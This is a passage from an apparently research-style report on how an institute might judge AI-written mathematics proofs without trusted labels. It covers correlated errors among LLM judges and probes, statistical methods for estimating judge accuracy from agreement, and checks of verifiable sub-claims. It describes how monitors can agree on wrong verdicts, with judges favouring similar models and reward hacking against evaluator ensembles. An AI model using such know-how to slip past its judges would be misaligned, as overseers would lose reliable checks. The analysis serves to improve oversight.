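Canavan and colleagues also tried to combine the benefits of both routes. They trained some probes on the CCS objective and the easy labels together. Other methods were ensembles that summed the scores of 128 or 256 probes, either random ones or the leading PCA directions. One ensemble was the hybrid described earlier, which uses the easy labels to weight the probes. Another added probes one at a time, first reversing any that disagreed with the current ensemble on at least half the examples.

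These methods helped in some tests but not reliably. The PCA ensembles avoided sorting by political leaning on LIAR, but they still sorted the online comments by toxicity. When nearly all the training sequences of commands were safe, none of the combined methods exceeded 0.75, so on the larger model they did worse than the easy-label probe alone. Combining a failed route with a working one can evidently give worse results than using the working one alone. An institute would do better to keep its two judges separate at first and look at where they disagree.

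### What the results imply about agreement

Nobody appears to have published a count of how often the two routes are wrong about the same examples. Canavan and colleagues score every method against the correct answers but don't report how often one method's answers match another's. Their code and data are public, so another team could probably get the count by rerunning the methods. The accuracy results still support some rough inferences.

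Two methods could often agree on LIAR even if neither had learned to distinguish true statements from false ones. Suppose each method's answers match a statement's political leaning 90 percent of the time, with independent errors. The two methods would agree on 0.9² + 0.1² = 82 percent of the statements. About half of their shared answers would be wrong, because political leaning and factual correctness are uncorrelated in this dataset.

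On the command sequences, the two methods must disagree on some pairs because their AUROCs differ. The method with an AUROC of 0.87 correctly ranks 87 percent of the pairs of one safe and one malicious sequence, while the other correctly ranks 75 percent. They must therefore order at least 12 percent of the pairs differently, and could differ on as many as 38 percent (13 + 25) if their errors never overlapped. An institute that compared the two methods would have some warning that one of them had a problem.

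The failure on LIAR seems to have come from the model, which both routes used, but the failure on the command sequences came from a training set that only the label-free methods used. Comparing the routes is therefore a reasonable test of whether the hard set suited label-free training or whether the easy labels generalized badly, but a poor test of whether the model's most salient concept is the intended one, which is the institute's main worry.

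Even with a useful warning, the institute would not know which judge to trust. The easy-label probe was better on the larger model when the training set was unbalanced, but a label-free probe with balanced data was better on the smaller model. The institute would not know which of these situations it was in.

Comparing bootstrapped prompting with the PCA ensembles would probably have exposed two failures that comparing the two standard routes did not. Bootstrapped prompting followed political leaning on LIAR and the ensembles followed toxicity in the online comments, but neither made the other's mistake. This pair is easy to pick once the correct answers are known, and both methods might well fail on another task. Still, the result suggests that how a method elicits the model's judgment can matter as much as whether it learned from easy labels.

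All these results come from fairly small models that are now two years old, and Canavan and colleagues did not test methods that retrain the whole model. Factual correctness might be more salient than politics in a stronger model. These experiments don't address the separate question of whether soundness would be more salient than persuasiveness in research mathematics.

### Using a different model for the second route

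If the shared base model is the main problem, the institute could build its second judge from another company's model. The relevant studies compare models doing the same task in much the same way, so they measure the effect of changing the model while keeping the route the same.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) examined questions that two models both got wrong, using the answers of 71 models on one set of multiple-choice questions and 349 models on another. Ding made the same comparison between GPT-4.1 and three Claude models on 46 graduate-level science questions.

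In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, Rao and Callison-Burch (2026) tested a judge with a different design. Their main example, Jev, is a decision model that gives a probability for each permitted answer and writes no text. They compared it with three language models from different companies on 5,003 judgments that also had human labels.

| Models compared | Measure | Observed | Expected from independent errors |
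|---|---|---|---|
| Pairs from 71 models (Kim and colleagues) | Same wrong answer when both are wrong | 60% | 33% |
| Pairs from 349 models (Kim and colleagues) | Same wrong answer when both are wrong | 42% | 13% |
| GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 (Ding) | Same wrong answer when both are wrong | 71% | 38% |
| Jev and three language models (Rao and Callison-Burch) | Language models repeat Jev's most confident errors | 96% | 50% |

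None of these figures cleanly measures how alike the models are. Kim and colleagues' baselines assume that all wrong options are equally tempting, which exam writers try hard to avoid. Ding's baseline allows for each model's preference for certain options, but the comparison with Sonnet covers only 14 questions. With Claude Opus 4.7, the models chose the same wrong option on 6 of 12 questions, which could be chance. The 96 percent figure covers only Jev's most confident errors, and some of those may reflect a difference between how people and models interpret a rating scale. Still, the results all suggest that errors are shared, and that even a judge that works quite differently from a language model tends to be wrong on the same items.

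Choosing models from different companies reduces shared mistakes only modestly. In Kim and colleagues' data, sharing a developer raised the rate of identical wrong answers by only 2 to 7 points, after allowing for accuracy and other shared features. Two models from different companies, with no publicly known connection, gave the same answer on 99.87 percent of the questions both got wrong. In *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026) found that pairing models from different families lowered the error correlation from 0.36 to 0.26 but barely changed the rate of false agreement.

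Better models also make more similar mistakes. In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) measured similarity after removing the agreement expected from accuracy alone. They sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with others in its group from different developers. Similarity rose with accuracy but was only slightly higher on harder questions, so difficulty does not seem to explain the trend. The trend was stronger among models trained to follow instructions, which modestly supports the institute's use of base models.

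Similar mistakes are less of a problem when judges make fewer of them. Suppose two judges answer a balanced set of yes-or-no questions. By the formulas given earlier, if each has 70 percent accuracy and their errors have a correlation of 0.2, they would be right on 80 percent of the questions where they agree. With 90 percent accuracy and a correlation of 0.6, they would be right on 93 percent. If the institute has to choose between more accurate judges and more varied ones, it should often choose accuracy, but it can't measure which judges are more accurate on research-level mathematics.

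Evidence also suggests that different models know different things. Goel and colleagues trained stronger models on labels from weaker ones, using 12 pairs of models and 15 tasks. The stronger model gained more when the two models' mistakes had been less similar before training. Some of that gain came from knowledge that the stronger model apparently lacked. The weaker model correctly answered some questions that the stronger model got wrong even after training on correct labels. When the stronger model was trained on the weaker model's labels instead, it got 42.2 percent of those questions right. A second model can therefore supply some knowledge that the first lacks, which a second route through the same model cannot do.

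### The system that wrote the solutions

The institute's solutions come from AI systems that may share the judges' mistakes. If a solver treats a false lemma as true, it will use the lemma in its proofs, and a judge that makes the same mistake will accept them. Two judges could then be highly accurate on solutions by people and still agree on the wrong verdict for many of this solver's solutions.

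When Kim and colleagues used one model's answers as the key for grading others, the judge overestimated the accuracy of models less accurate than itself, because it counted a wrong answer as right whenever it had made the same mistake. The effect was especially large for models from the judge's own company or family. Goel and colleagues found that judges also favored models that made mistakes similar to their own, even after controlling for accuracy. For example, Qwen2.5-72B judged its smaller relative, Qwen2.5-7B, to be right 71 percent of the time and Llama-3.1-70B 67 percent of the time. But on a multiple-choice version of the test with known answers, the smaller Qwen model scored 41 percent and the Llama model 51 percent.

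The institute should therefore compare each judge's mistakes with the solver's as well as with the other judge's, which it can do on problems with known answers. If it has solutions from several systems, it could also check whether each judge rates solutions from the system most like itself unusually favorably. This check needs no labels for the research-level solutions.

### How much agreement is still worth

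Correlated errors make agreement weaker evidence but not worthless. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven families decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither. The study counted the majority view of 100 people as the correct answer for each of 1,000 items. To express how much independent information a panel contains, Kohli used a formula from survey sampling:

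effective votes = k / (1 + (k − 1)φ),

where k is the number of judges and φ is the average error correlation between pairs of them. With nine judges and a φ of 0.391, this gives 9 / 4.13 = 2.18 votes. Adding more judges with the same correlation could never bring the total above 1 / 0.391, or about 2.6. Two such judges are worth about 1.4 votes.

All nine judges gave the same answer on 319 items, and 90.9 percent of those answers were correct. When at least one judge dissented, the majority was correct only 63.1 percent of the time. The panel was 72.0 percent accurate overall, so unanimity raised the odds that an answer was correct from about 2.6 to 1 to about 10 to 1. An institute with limited expert time would therefore be right to send the disputed items to experts first. But if nine judges of this quality made errors independently, only about 0.02 percent of their unanimous answers would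 be wrong, compared with 9.1 percent for the real panel.

Kohli tried several ways to make the judges more independent. Rewording the prompt, reversing the order of the labels and adding randomness to the answers left the total between 2.15 and 2.18 votes. Asking the judges to reason first lowered it to 1.94. All nine judges received the same new wording each time, so the experiment did not test giving each judge a different one. Keeping only the best judge from each family lowered the total to 1.93. In each of the three most similar pairs, the two judges came from different companies.

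People provided more independent information than the models. Kohli estimates that panels of ten people were worth 4.0 to 5.8 votes across three sets of items. This comparison favors people, because the majority view of the same 100 annotators defines the correct answer. If most of them misread a sentence, a model that reads it properly is marked wrong. This doesn't fully explain the models' low total, because the nine models were worth only 1.99 votes on a set of preference questions with fixed correct answers.

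Larger panels do not solve the problem. Li, Yu and Li (2026), in *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?*, repeated the exercise with 32 models and got 1.97 to 2.23 votes. They also found that replacing one or two strong but redundant models in a small panel with weaker ones could make the panel more diverse and raise its accuracy by 0.1 to 1.1 points. But they needed human labels to find the replacements, so the institute could not choose its panel for research-level mathematics this way.

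A majority vote can also be less accurate than the best single judge. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a vote among 15 models was 84.3 percent accurate, although at least one model was right on 98.4 percent of the questions. The best single model was 90.5 percent accurate, but an institute without labels does not know which model is best. In Kohli's main test, the panel was 72.0 percent accurate and the average judge 67.5 percent, so the panel was a better choice than a judge picked at random.

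Agreement is also better evidence when models can be wrong in many different ways. *LLMs as a Jury* (2026) found that agreement among different models can identify correct answers to reasoning problems better than a judge trained to score each step of a solution. It describes a wrong answer as a shared, tempting mistake with probability s, and otherwise as a mistake peculiar to the model. If s is 0.6, two models that are both wrong will both make the tempting mistake 0.6² = 36 percent of the time. Otherwise they will usually disagree, which shows that at least one of them is wrong. But if the only possible answers are "sound" and "unsound", two models that are both wrong will always agree, so comparing them won't reveal the mistake.

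The institute could recover some of this advantage by asking each judge to name the first step that fails. If two judges pick the same step from a 40-step proof, their verdict is more believable than if both had only answered "unsound". This doesn't help with solutions that both judges accept, because the judges name no faulty step in those.

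## What can be estimated from unlabelled answers alone

The institute cannot count the mistakes that two judges share on research-level solutions, because it has no trusted labels for them. But it can measure how often the judges agree, which depends partly on how accurate they are. Since the 1970s, statisticians have tried to estimate accuracy from agreement. Their methods work well when the judges' errors are independent, but tend to overestimate the judges' accuracy when the errors overlap.

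### Two judges, then three

Suppose judge 1 is right with probability a₁ and judge 2 with probability a₂. Each is as likely to err on a sound solution as on an unsound one, and their errors are independent. They agree when both are right or both are wrong, so

A₁₂ = a₁a₂ + (1 − a₁)(1 − a₂).

Doubling both sides, subtracting one and factoring gives

2A₁₂ − 1 = (2a₁ − 1)(2a₂ − 1).

A judge with accuracy a has an edge over guessing of 2a − 1, which is 0 for a coin and 1 for a perfect judge. If the institute's two judges agree on 62 percent of solutions, their edges multiply to 0.24. This gives one equation with two unknowns, so the institute can't tell whether judge 1 is 80 percent accurate and judge 2 70 percent, both are about 74.5 percent accurate, or judge 1 is perfect and judge 2 is only 62 percent accurate.

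A third judge adds one unknown and two more agreement rates. Multiplying the equations for the two pairs that include judge 1, then dividing by the equation for the remaining pair, gives

(2a₁ − 1)² = (2A₁₂ − 1)(2A₁₃ − 1) / (2A₂₃ − 1).

If judge 3 is 75 percent accurate, it agrees with judge 1 on 65 percent of solutions and with judge 2 on 60 percent. The right-hand side is then 0.24 × 0.30 / 0.20 = 0.36, so judge 1's edge is 0.6 or −0.6 and its accuracy is 0.8 or 0.2. Both fit the agreement rates, because judges with accuracies of 0.2, 0.3 and 0.25 would agree exactly as often as judges with accuracies of 0.8, 0.7 and 0.75. People normally choose between them by assuming that the judges do better than chance.

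If the errors of judges 1 and 2 have a correlation of 0.4, as in an earlier example, their agreement rises from 62 to 76.7 percent while their accuracies stay the same. Judge 3's errors remain independent of theirs. The last column shows the estimates an institute would get if it still assumed that all three judges' errors were independent.

| Judge | True accuracy | Estimate with independent errors | Estimate when judges 1 and 2 share errors |
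|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.95 |
| 2 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.80 |
| 3 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.67 |

The calculation treats the extra agreement as extra accuracy. It also lowers the estimate for judge 3, the only one with independent errors, and moves that judge from second place to last. The institute could not detect the error from the output, because the three estimates reproduce the three agreement rates exactly. The formula would give judge 1 an impossible accuracy above 100 percent only if judges 1 and 2 agreed on more than 83.3 percent of solutions.

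The equations also cannot show whether the judges are marking soundness or something else. Suppose all three judges mark by persuasiveness, and are right about persuasiveness 80, 70 and 75 percent of the time with independent errors. They would agree as often as before, and the calculation would return the same accuracies, but the judges might be much less accurate about soundness. Adding a fourth judge would usually expose an unusual link between two of them, because four judges have six agreement rates and only four accuracies, so such a link would usually make the equations inconsistent. It would not expose four judges who all marked by persuasiveness, because with independent errors they would satisfy all six equations.

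### How medicine handled the problem

Doctors often have to assess a diagnostic test without knowing for certain who is ill. Walter and Irwig cite a finding that about a third of medical articles evaluating diagnostic tests used no well-defined gold standard. They warn against treating one observer, such as a senior clinician, as error-free, because this biases the error rates estimated for the other observers. An institute that scored its label-free judge against its easy-label judge would likewise be treating the easy-label judge as error-free.

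*Measuring the reliability of clinical data* argues for using three observers. Three independent observers are enough to estimate each one's sensitivity (how often they detect the condition when it is present) and specificity (how often they report no condition when it is absent). With only two, one can compute kappa but not either observer's error rates. The paper's example is a series of patients whom three radiologists assessed independently.

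Dawid and Skene (1979) developed the standard method, in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error-Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, to estimate how often clinicians record a patient's answers wrongly when nobody has the true answers. The method starts with a guess at the true answers, such as the majority's, and calculates each observer's error rates as if the guess were right. It then revises the guess, giving more weight to observers who seem reliable, and repeats both steps until the estimates barely change. It allows more than two possible answers, and an observer's error rates can depend on the true answer. It assumes that, for a given true answer, observers make mistakes independently.

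*Estimating the Error Rates of Diagnostic Tests* (Hui and Walter, 1980) gives a method that needs only two tests, which makes it more attractive for an institute with two routes. Both tests are applied to two populations with different disease prevalence. Each population yields three independent frequencies, for a total of six, and there are six unknowns: each test's false-positive and false-negative rates, and the prevalence in each population. The method assumes that the tests err independently given the patient's true state, and that each test has the same error rates in both populations.

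Hui and Walter applied their method to two skin tests for tuberculosis, Mantoux and Tine, given to 555 people from a school district and 1,322 from a sanatorium. It estimated a prevalence of 2.7 percent in the school district and 71.7 percent in the sanatorium, and that Mantoux missed 3.4 percent of cases and Tine 3.1 percent. The estimates of missed cases were close to the 3.0 and 3.3 percent found in a separate study of 362 patients with tuberculosis confirmed by culture. That study did not check the estimates of false alarms. Hui and Walter say that independence is a reasonable assumption for tests with unrelated bases, such as an X-ray and a blood test, but two skin tests don't fit that description well.

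The institute could try this if its solutions came from both a strong AI system and a weaker one, since the strong system's solutions would presumably be sound more often. But the strong system's mistakes are probably harder to spot, so the judges would accept a larger share of its unsound solutions, which would violate the assumption of equal error rates. Using school-level and research-level solutions as the two populations would violate it more severely.

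### Estimating accuracy in machine learning

Platanios, Blum and Mitchell tried to drop the assumption of independence in *Estimating Accuracy from Unlabeled Data* (2014). They start from the earlier equation relating two judges' agreement to their accuracies and shared errors, which holds whether or not the errors are independent. With N classifiers there are 2^N − N − 1 such equations, one for each group of two or more. There are 2^N − 1 unknown error rates, one for each classifier and one for how often all members of each larger group err together. There are always N more unknowns than equations, so the system has infinitely many solutions. They choose the one in which the errors are as close to independent as the agreement rates allow.

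This worked well on data from NELL, a system that learned from the web to sort noun phrases into categories such as rivers and fruit. Four classifiers used different evidence, such as the spelling of a phrase or the verbs that occur with it. An exact calculation that assumed three of them were independent gave estimates of their error rates that were off by 2.82 percentage points on average, and some of the values were impossible. Minimizing dependence among all four gave estimates that were off by only 0.49 points on average. In a second test, classifiers used brain scans to identify which of two story passages a person was reading. The estimates were off by an average of 4.36 points with eight classifiers and 10.97 with four.

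NELL's developers tried hard to make its classifiers' errors independent, but pairs of classifiers still erred together about nine times as often as they would have with independent errors. The method tolerates this amount of dependence but still favours the solution with the least dependence, and the institute has no reason to favour that solution when the judges are built on one base model. In the three-judge example, the method would return 0.95, 0.80 and 0.67, because that solution involves no dependence at all.

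*Agreement-on-the-Line* (Baek, Jiang and colleagues, 2022) describes a way to predict a neural network's accuracy on a new kind of data without labels for that data. When the data changes, for instance from clear pictures to foggy ones, plotting different networks' accuracies before the change against their accuracies after it often gives points close to a straight line, provided both axes use a scale that stretches values near 0 and 100 percent. Baek and colleagues found that in those cases the rates at which pairs of networks agree fall on nearly the same line. Measuring agreement requires no labels, so one can fit the line to the agreement rates and use it to predict a network's accuracy on the new data from its accuracy on the familiar data.

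For foggy pictures, the agreement line has a slope of 0.870 and an intercept of −0.239, and the accuracy line has a slope of 0.834 and an intercept of −0.228. For a network that is 95 percent accurate on clear pictures, the agreement line predicts about 88.3 percent accuracy on foggy ones, and the accuracy line predicts about 87.4 percent. Wherever the pattern held, the predictions were within 2 points on average. It did not hold for images of cancer tissue or photographs from wildlife cameras, but the agreement rates didn't form a clear line there either, so a user would have been warned without needing any new labels.

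The institute has the labelled school-level solutions and unlabelled research-level ones that the method needs, but it has no reason to expect the pattern. Baek and colleagues call the pattern unintuitive and say there is no prior reason for agreement and accuracy to be connected in this way. They also found the matching lines only among neural networks, not among older kinds of classifier. If every judge the institute trains marked by persuasiveness, the judges would agree about as often on research-level solutions as on school-level ones, so the line would predict almost no loss of accuracy. But their actual accuracy would be about 70 percent in the earlier example, where soundness and persuasiveness gave the same answer on only 700 of the 1,000 solutions.

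### Models of dependent errors

Recent extensions specify how errors depend on one another instead of assuming they are independent. The simplest deals with repeated answers from one model. Zhang and Martinez (2025), in *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications*, asked seven open models, ten times per item, whether a proposed answer to a reasoning question was correct. They used 250 items and three sets of instructions, which gave 52,500 judgments. On the standard items, ten repeated judgments contained as much information as 1.07 to 1.81 independent ones.

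They then fitted a model in the tradition of Dawid and Skene that treats the ten judgments as independent. It underestimated the total error rate (false acceptances plus false rejections) in all 42 combinations of judge, instructions and item set, by a median of 0.31. Its 95 percent intervals for the false acceptance rate never contained the true value. A judge that repeats itself mostly gives ten acceptances or none, and if the judgments are assumed to be independent, that unanimity counts as evidence of accuracy.

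Zhang and Martinez add one parameter for the correlation between a judge's answers to the same item, which generally requires at least five answers per item to estimate. On the standard items, the new 95 percent intervals contained the actual false acceptance rate about 90 percent of the time. The method did worst on the harder items when the judges received no reference answer and had to solve the problem themselves. All seven judges then accepted wrong answers at least as often as right ones. Because the method assumes that judges beat chance, it could not represent their true error rates and ranked the answers worse than chance. The judges were small models, with at most 32 billion parameters, but the institute's problems are also hard and lack reference answers, so its judges may not beat chance either.

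For panels of different judges, Balasubramanian, Podkopaev and Kasiviswanathan (2026), in *Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge via Ising Models*, add a term for each pair. If Jⱼ is 1 when judge j accepts a solution and 0 otherwise, the logarithm of the odds that the solution is sound becomes

b₀ + Σ aⱼJⱼ + Σ bⱼₖJⱼJₖ,

where the second sum runs over pairs. When two judges tend to accept the same unsound solutions, bⱼₖ is negative and their joint acceptance counts for less than the sum of their separate votes.

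They prove that ignoring these pair terms can cause errors that adding more judges does not remove. In one case, every judge is better than chance, but with some fixed probability most of the panel moves together to the wrong answer. As the panel grows, a rule that assumes independence keeps getting a constant share of items wrong, while the best possible rule gets almost none wrong. It can do this because the judges move together for one true label and not for the other, so the clustering is evidence of the label. On three real tasks with six judges, their method did better than the classical ones. The proof, however, compares rules that already contain the correct description of how the judges behave on each kind of item. To use clustering this way, the institute would have to know whether its judges cluster more on sound solutions or on unsound ones.

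Chen, Rambachan and Tamer (2026), in *Partial Identification from LLM Prompts*, show what remains when nobody assumes anything about the dependence. Let θ be the share of solutions that are sound, and p the observed frequency of some pattern of verdicts, such as "judges 1 and 2 accept, judge 3 rejects". Suppose the pattern is equally common among sound and unsound solutions. Its overall frequency is then

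θp + (1 − θ)p = p,

whatever θ is. The same works for every pattern at once, so any share from 0 to 100 percent fits the data perfectly, however many judges there are. Adding the assumption that sound solutions attract at least as many acceptances as unsound ones doesn't help, because "at least as many" includes equality.

Outside information does help. If a judge accepts at least a share a of sound solutions and rejects at least a share b of unsound ones, and accepts a share w overall, then

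(w + b − 1) / b ≤ θ ≤ w / a,

with the limits cut off at 0 and 1. Suppose the institute's judge accepts 600 of the 1,000 solutions, and the institute has grounds to think that a is at least 0.8 and b at least 0.7. Between 429 and 750 of the solutions are then sound. That is a wide range, but it needs no assumption about how errors depend on one another. In an example on toxic text with three language models, using what was known about each model separately roughly halved the width of the range compared with using only the number of votes. The figures for a and b must hold on research-level solutions, however, and the institute has measured them only on school-level ones.

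### Errors that every judge makes

For judges that give scores instead of yes-or-no answers, *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (Afrin and Shihab, 2026) models each judge's score for a response as the response's true quality plus that judge's error (leaving aside constant offsets). Suppose three judges all give a response 0.9. Its quality may be 0.9 with no errors, or 0.4 with every judge adding 0.5. In general, adding any amount to the quality and subtracting the same amount from every judge's error leaves all the scores unchanged. Therefore, no statistic computed from the scores alone can identify an error common to all the judges.

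Disagreement measures only the remainder. If every judge's error is a shared part c plus an individual part u, and these parts are independent of one another, then for J judges

variance of the average score's error = Var(c) + Var(u) / J,

expected disagreement = Var(u) × (J − 1) / J.

Averaging over more judges reduces the contribution of their individual errors, u, but not of the error they share, c. Disagreement depends only on u, so judges can agree almost completely while their average is badly wrong.

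This matters more if the institute uses the panel to choose among solutions. Picking the top-scoring of K solutions favours those whose quality the panel overestimates. Afrin and Shihab prove that, under assumptions about how often large errors occur, the expected overestimate from these errors is at most √(2v log K), where v bounds the spread of the error in the average score. Going from 10 candidates to 1,000 multiplies that limit by about 1.7.

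The remedy is an outside measure of quality, which the paper calls an anchor. A single noisy anchor is not enough, because its errors appear in the calculation as an error shared by all the judges. Two anchors solve this if their errors are independent of each other and of the judges' errors. The paper suggests combining different mechanisms, such as an exact verifier and a separate judge, rather than two closely related language models.

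### False agreement and the consistency floor

Known logical links between questions add a little outside information without requiring labels. In a 2017 paper also titled *Estimating Accuracy from Unlabeled Data*, Platanios, Poon and colleagues extended their estimates to sets of questions with such links, such as categories that exclude one another. Gorbett and colleagues use contradictions between linked answers to put a lower limit on the errors that two judges share, without estimating either judge's accuracy.

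They define false agreement as both judges accepting the same false claim. Let p₁ and p₂ be the shares of false claims that each judge accepts, and let E₁ and E₂ equal 1 when the judge accepts a false claim and 0 otherwise. The rate of false agreement is the average of E₁E₂, which equals the product of the separate averages plus the covariance. The covariance is the correlation ρ times the two standard deviations, so

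FA = p₁p₂ + ρ √(p₁(1 − p₁) p₂(1 − p₂)).

The error rates alone also restrict it, by what statisticians call the Fréchet limits:

max(0, p₁ + p₂ − 1) ≤ FA ≤ min(p₁, p₂).

Two judges can't both be wrong more often than the better one is wrong, and if their error rates add up to more than 100 percent, some errors must coincide. These limits can be far apart. If one judge accepts 10 percent of false claims and the other accepts 5 percent, both would accept 0.5 percent if their errors were independent, and 5 percent if the first judge also made every error the second made.

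The consistency floor can be computed without labels, unlike every term in these formulas. It uses complement pairs, such as "sixty-one is larger than seventy-two" and "sixty-one is smaller than seventy-two", of which exactly one is true. If both judges accept both claims, they have both accepted the false one, whichever it is. The share of pairs on which this happens is therefore a lower bound on the rate of false agreement. This is possible despite the result of Chen and colleagues because the construction of the pairs fixes in advance how many of the claims are true.

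In the paper's example, two judges read 100 such pairs, and both accept the false claim in 10. In 6 of those 10 pairs, both also accept the true claim. False agreement is therefore 10 percent, and the floor of 6 percent can be calculated without knowing which number is larger. In the other 4 pairs, at least one judge accepts the false claim and rejects the true one, which Gorbett and colleagues call a flip.

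Unlabelled answers cannot show when both judges flip the same pair, meaning that both get both claims wrong. Suppose both judges accept "this solution is sound" and reject "this solution contains a fatal error". They are right about both claims if the solution is sound and wrong about both if it is unsound, but their answers are the same in either case. The shared-flip rate is therefore not identifiable from unlabelled answers.

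The same argument shows that the floor can't be raised. False agreement lies between the floor and the share of pairs on which both judges accept some claim in common, and it can equal either limit, depending on which claims are true. If the two judges in the example accepted a common claim in 80 of the 100 pairs, at least 6 of those 80 agreements, or 7.5 percent, would be about a false claim. The real figure would be 12.5 percent, but the answers alone could not rule out 100 percent.

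The floor is usually zero for the institute's main worry. A persuasion judge that reads a polished but unsound solution accepts the claim that it is sound and rejects the claim that it has a fatal error, so its answers are wrong but consistent. Two such judges produce a shared flip every time. The floor is also low for judges trained to be consistent.

### How much shared error the floor finds

Gorbett and colleagues tested this on 15 open models from five families, with 1.7 to 405 billion parameters. The five datasets contained simple facts and number comparisons, common misconceptions, questions about passages, judgments of whether one sentence follows from another, and film reviews. They read each model's answers both from the probability it gave to "yes" and with probes trained on true labels. They then compared pairs of models read in the same way, which gave 498 combinations of model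 pair and dataset.

Models tend to answer "yes" too readily when asked directly, which produces many contradictions and makes the floor look more useful than it is. The researchers corrected for this by making each model's direct answers accept as many claims as its probe did. After this correction, the median share of jointly accepted claims that were false was 8 to 37 percent on three of the four datasets with complement pairs, while the floor was 2 to 11 percent. For probes, the median false share was 5 to 22 percent and the floor was 0.5 to 5 percent. On the fourth dataset, the facts and number comparisons, less than 3 percent of jointly accepted claims were false.

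They also used the data to test a Dawid–Skene estimate. If the estimate is accurate, two models should agree on a wrong answer no more often than the smaller of their estimated error rates. On film reviews, 51 of 78 pairs of models answering directly exceeded this limit, as did about as many pairs of probes. The estimate had counted shared mistakes as correct answers, as in the three-judge example.

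With the same correction for "yes" answers, probes shared fewer errors than direct answers. False agreement was 9.1 percent for one kind of probe and 13.3 percent for direct answers. Almost all of the difference came from the part due to error rates alone, p₁p₂, which was 5.4 percent for the probes and 9.3 percent for direct answers. The part due to correlation was about the same, at 3.7 and 4.0 percent, so the probes were more accurate but no more independent. The comparison favours the probes because they had learned from labels for the same datasets and the direct answers had not. Even so, when the better of two probes was wrong, the other disagreed only about 40 percent of the time.

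The formula also explains why mixing model families achieved so little. Correlation accounts for only about half of false agreement, so the lower correlation between families reduced false agreement by roughly one percentage point. With one kind of probe, false agreement was 9.8 percent within families and 8.9 percent across them. With the other, it was 8.4 percent within families and 8.9 percent across them. Rates for individual pairs ranged from 0.5 to 29 percent, so the choice of pair evidently matters a great deal, but model family is a poor basis for choosing one.

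Label-free probes on base models, which are the institute's starting point, did worst. CCS probes on base models were close to guessing, with AUROCs of 0.48 to 0.58. When both models in a pair were base models, their CCS probes accepted the same false claim 24.4 percent of the time, compared with 17.3 percent when neither was. The 24.4 percent figure is based on only 25 combinations.

The researchers also trained a detector to find the false claims among those that both probes had accepted. With one kind of probe, the detector had an AUROC of 0.82 on its training datasets and 0.64 on new ones. With the other kind, it had 0.73 and 0.66. On some new datasets it did worse than chance, so an institute that trained a detector on school-level mistakes could send experts to the wrong solutions. The detector worked as well with one model's activations as with both. Ranking the same claims with accurate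 truth probes worked better than the detector, with an AUROC of 0.90, which suggests that shared errors occur mostly because the judges aren't accurate enough.

A simpler score needs no labels beyond those used to train the probes. It ranks accepted claims by how close the less confident of the two probes came to rejecting them. Its AUROC was 0.77 with one kind of probe and 0.71 with the other, higher than the detector's on new datasets. Among the tenth of claims it ranked as most doubtful, 23 percent were false, compared with 10 percent of claims picked at random. The institute could use such a ranking to decide which accepted solutions its experts should read first. It would help with solutions that at least one judge accepted with low confidence. But two persuasion judges would both be confident about a polished, unsound proof, so the ranking would put it among the last to be read.

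## Checking the parts of an answer that can be verified

If two judges confidently make the same mistake, their answers won't reveal it, so the institute needs outside evidence to find it. Such evidence is often available because people can check some parts or consequences of an answer, called sub-claims, even when they can't check the whole answer. Perhaps nobody can tell whether a forty-page solution is sound, but someone can recompute a constant on page 12 or look up a lemma that the solution attributes to a published paper.

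| Kind of sub-claim | Example | What settles it |
|---|---|---|
| Step of an argument | Lemma 5 follows from Lemma 4 | A specialist, or a model looking at that step alone |
| Consequence to compute or test | The general formula gives 42 when n = 5 | Counting the cases directly |
| Code | A program finds no exception among 10,000 cases | Running the program |
| Formal proof | A Lean version of the main theorem | A proof checker |
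| Prediction | A certain constant, which another group is still computing, is below 0.31 | The other group's result |

Having a model check a step is the weakest of these checks, because the result is another judgement and may repeat the judges' mistakes. The results of calculations, programs and proof checkers don't depend on what anyone finds convincing.

Predictions have the advantage that the judge's training data can't contain the answers, because nobody knew them when it was trained. The institute could record its judges' marks now and score them over the next few years, as other people refute some solutions and formalize others. But it should choose predictions that facts will settle. Whether a good journal will accept a proof depends on whether careful readers find it convincing, which a persuasion judge would be good at predicting. Early results would also be unrepresentative, since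 the solutions that people settle first tend to have glaring errors or concern famous problems.

### From the parts to the whole

If a solution depends on a false sub-claim, the solution is unsound as written, though the theorem may still be true. Barkallah, Bailey and colleagues (2026), in *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification*, collected 100 mathematics papers whose authors later disclosed errors. In one, the authors corrected a lemma and the main results stood. In another, the error affected the main result, and the authors no longer know whether that result is true.

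A true sub-claim supports a solution only to the extent that an unsound solution would probably have failed the check. Since every sound solution passes,

P(sound | pass) = P(sound) / P(pass).

Suppose half the solutions are sound and all of them would pass the check. If 80 percent of the unsound ones would also pass, P(pass) is 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.9, and a pass raises the probability of soundness from 50 to 56 percent. If only 10 percent of the unsound ones would pass, a pass raises it to 91 percent. A surprising consequence that turns out to be true can therefore be stronger evidence than a dozen routine ones.

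Checking every step would settle the matter if the checks were perfect. *Right Is Not Enough* (2025) defines the correctness of a solution as a product,

V(s₁) × V(s₂) × … × V(sₙ),

where V is 1 for a step without errors and 0 for any other, so a single faulty step makes the whole product zero. When each step is only probably right, small doubts add up. If a solution has 20 steps, each 98 percent reliable, and errors are independent, all 20 are correct with probability 0.98²⁰, or about 67 percent. Without the assumption of independence, the figure could be anywhere from 60 percent, if no two steps ever failed together, to 98 percent, if they always did.

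In *Hard2Verify*, Pandit, Xu and colleagues (2025) had mathematicians grade 1,860 steps in 200 AI-written solutions, mostly to olympiad problems. The graders counted any step that relied on an earlier mistake as wrong. They marked 58 percent of the steps correct. Claude Sonnet 4 got more than half of its steps right, but only 4 of its 72 solutions were right from beginning to end.

An institute that cannot check every step can check a random sample. Suppose it draws 60 checkable steps at random and finds no errors. If 5 percent of all checkable steps were wrong, the chance of finding no errors in the sample would be 0.95⁶⁰, or about 4.6 percent. The institute can therefore be 95 percent confident that the error rate among checkable steps is below about 5 percent. Dividing 3 by the number of clean checks gives approximately this limit, so lowering it to 1 percent would take about 300 checks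 with no errors.

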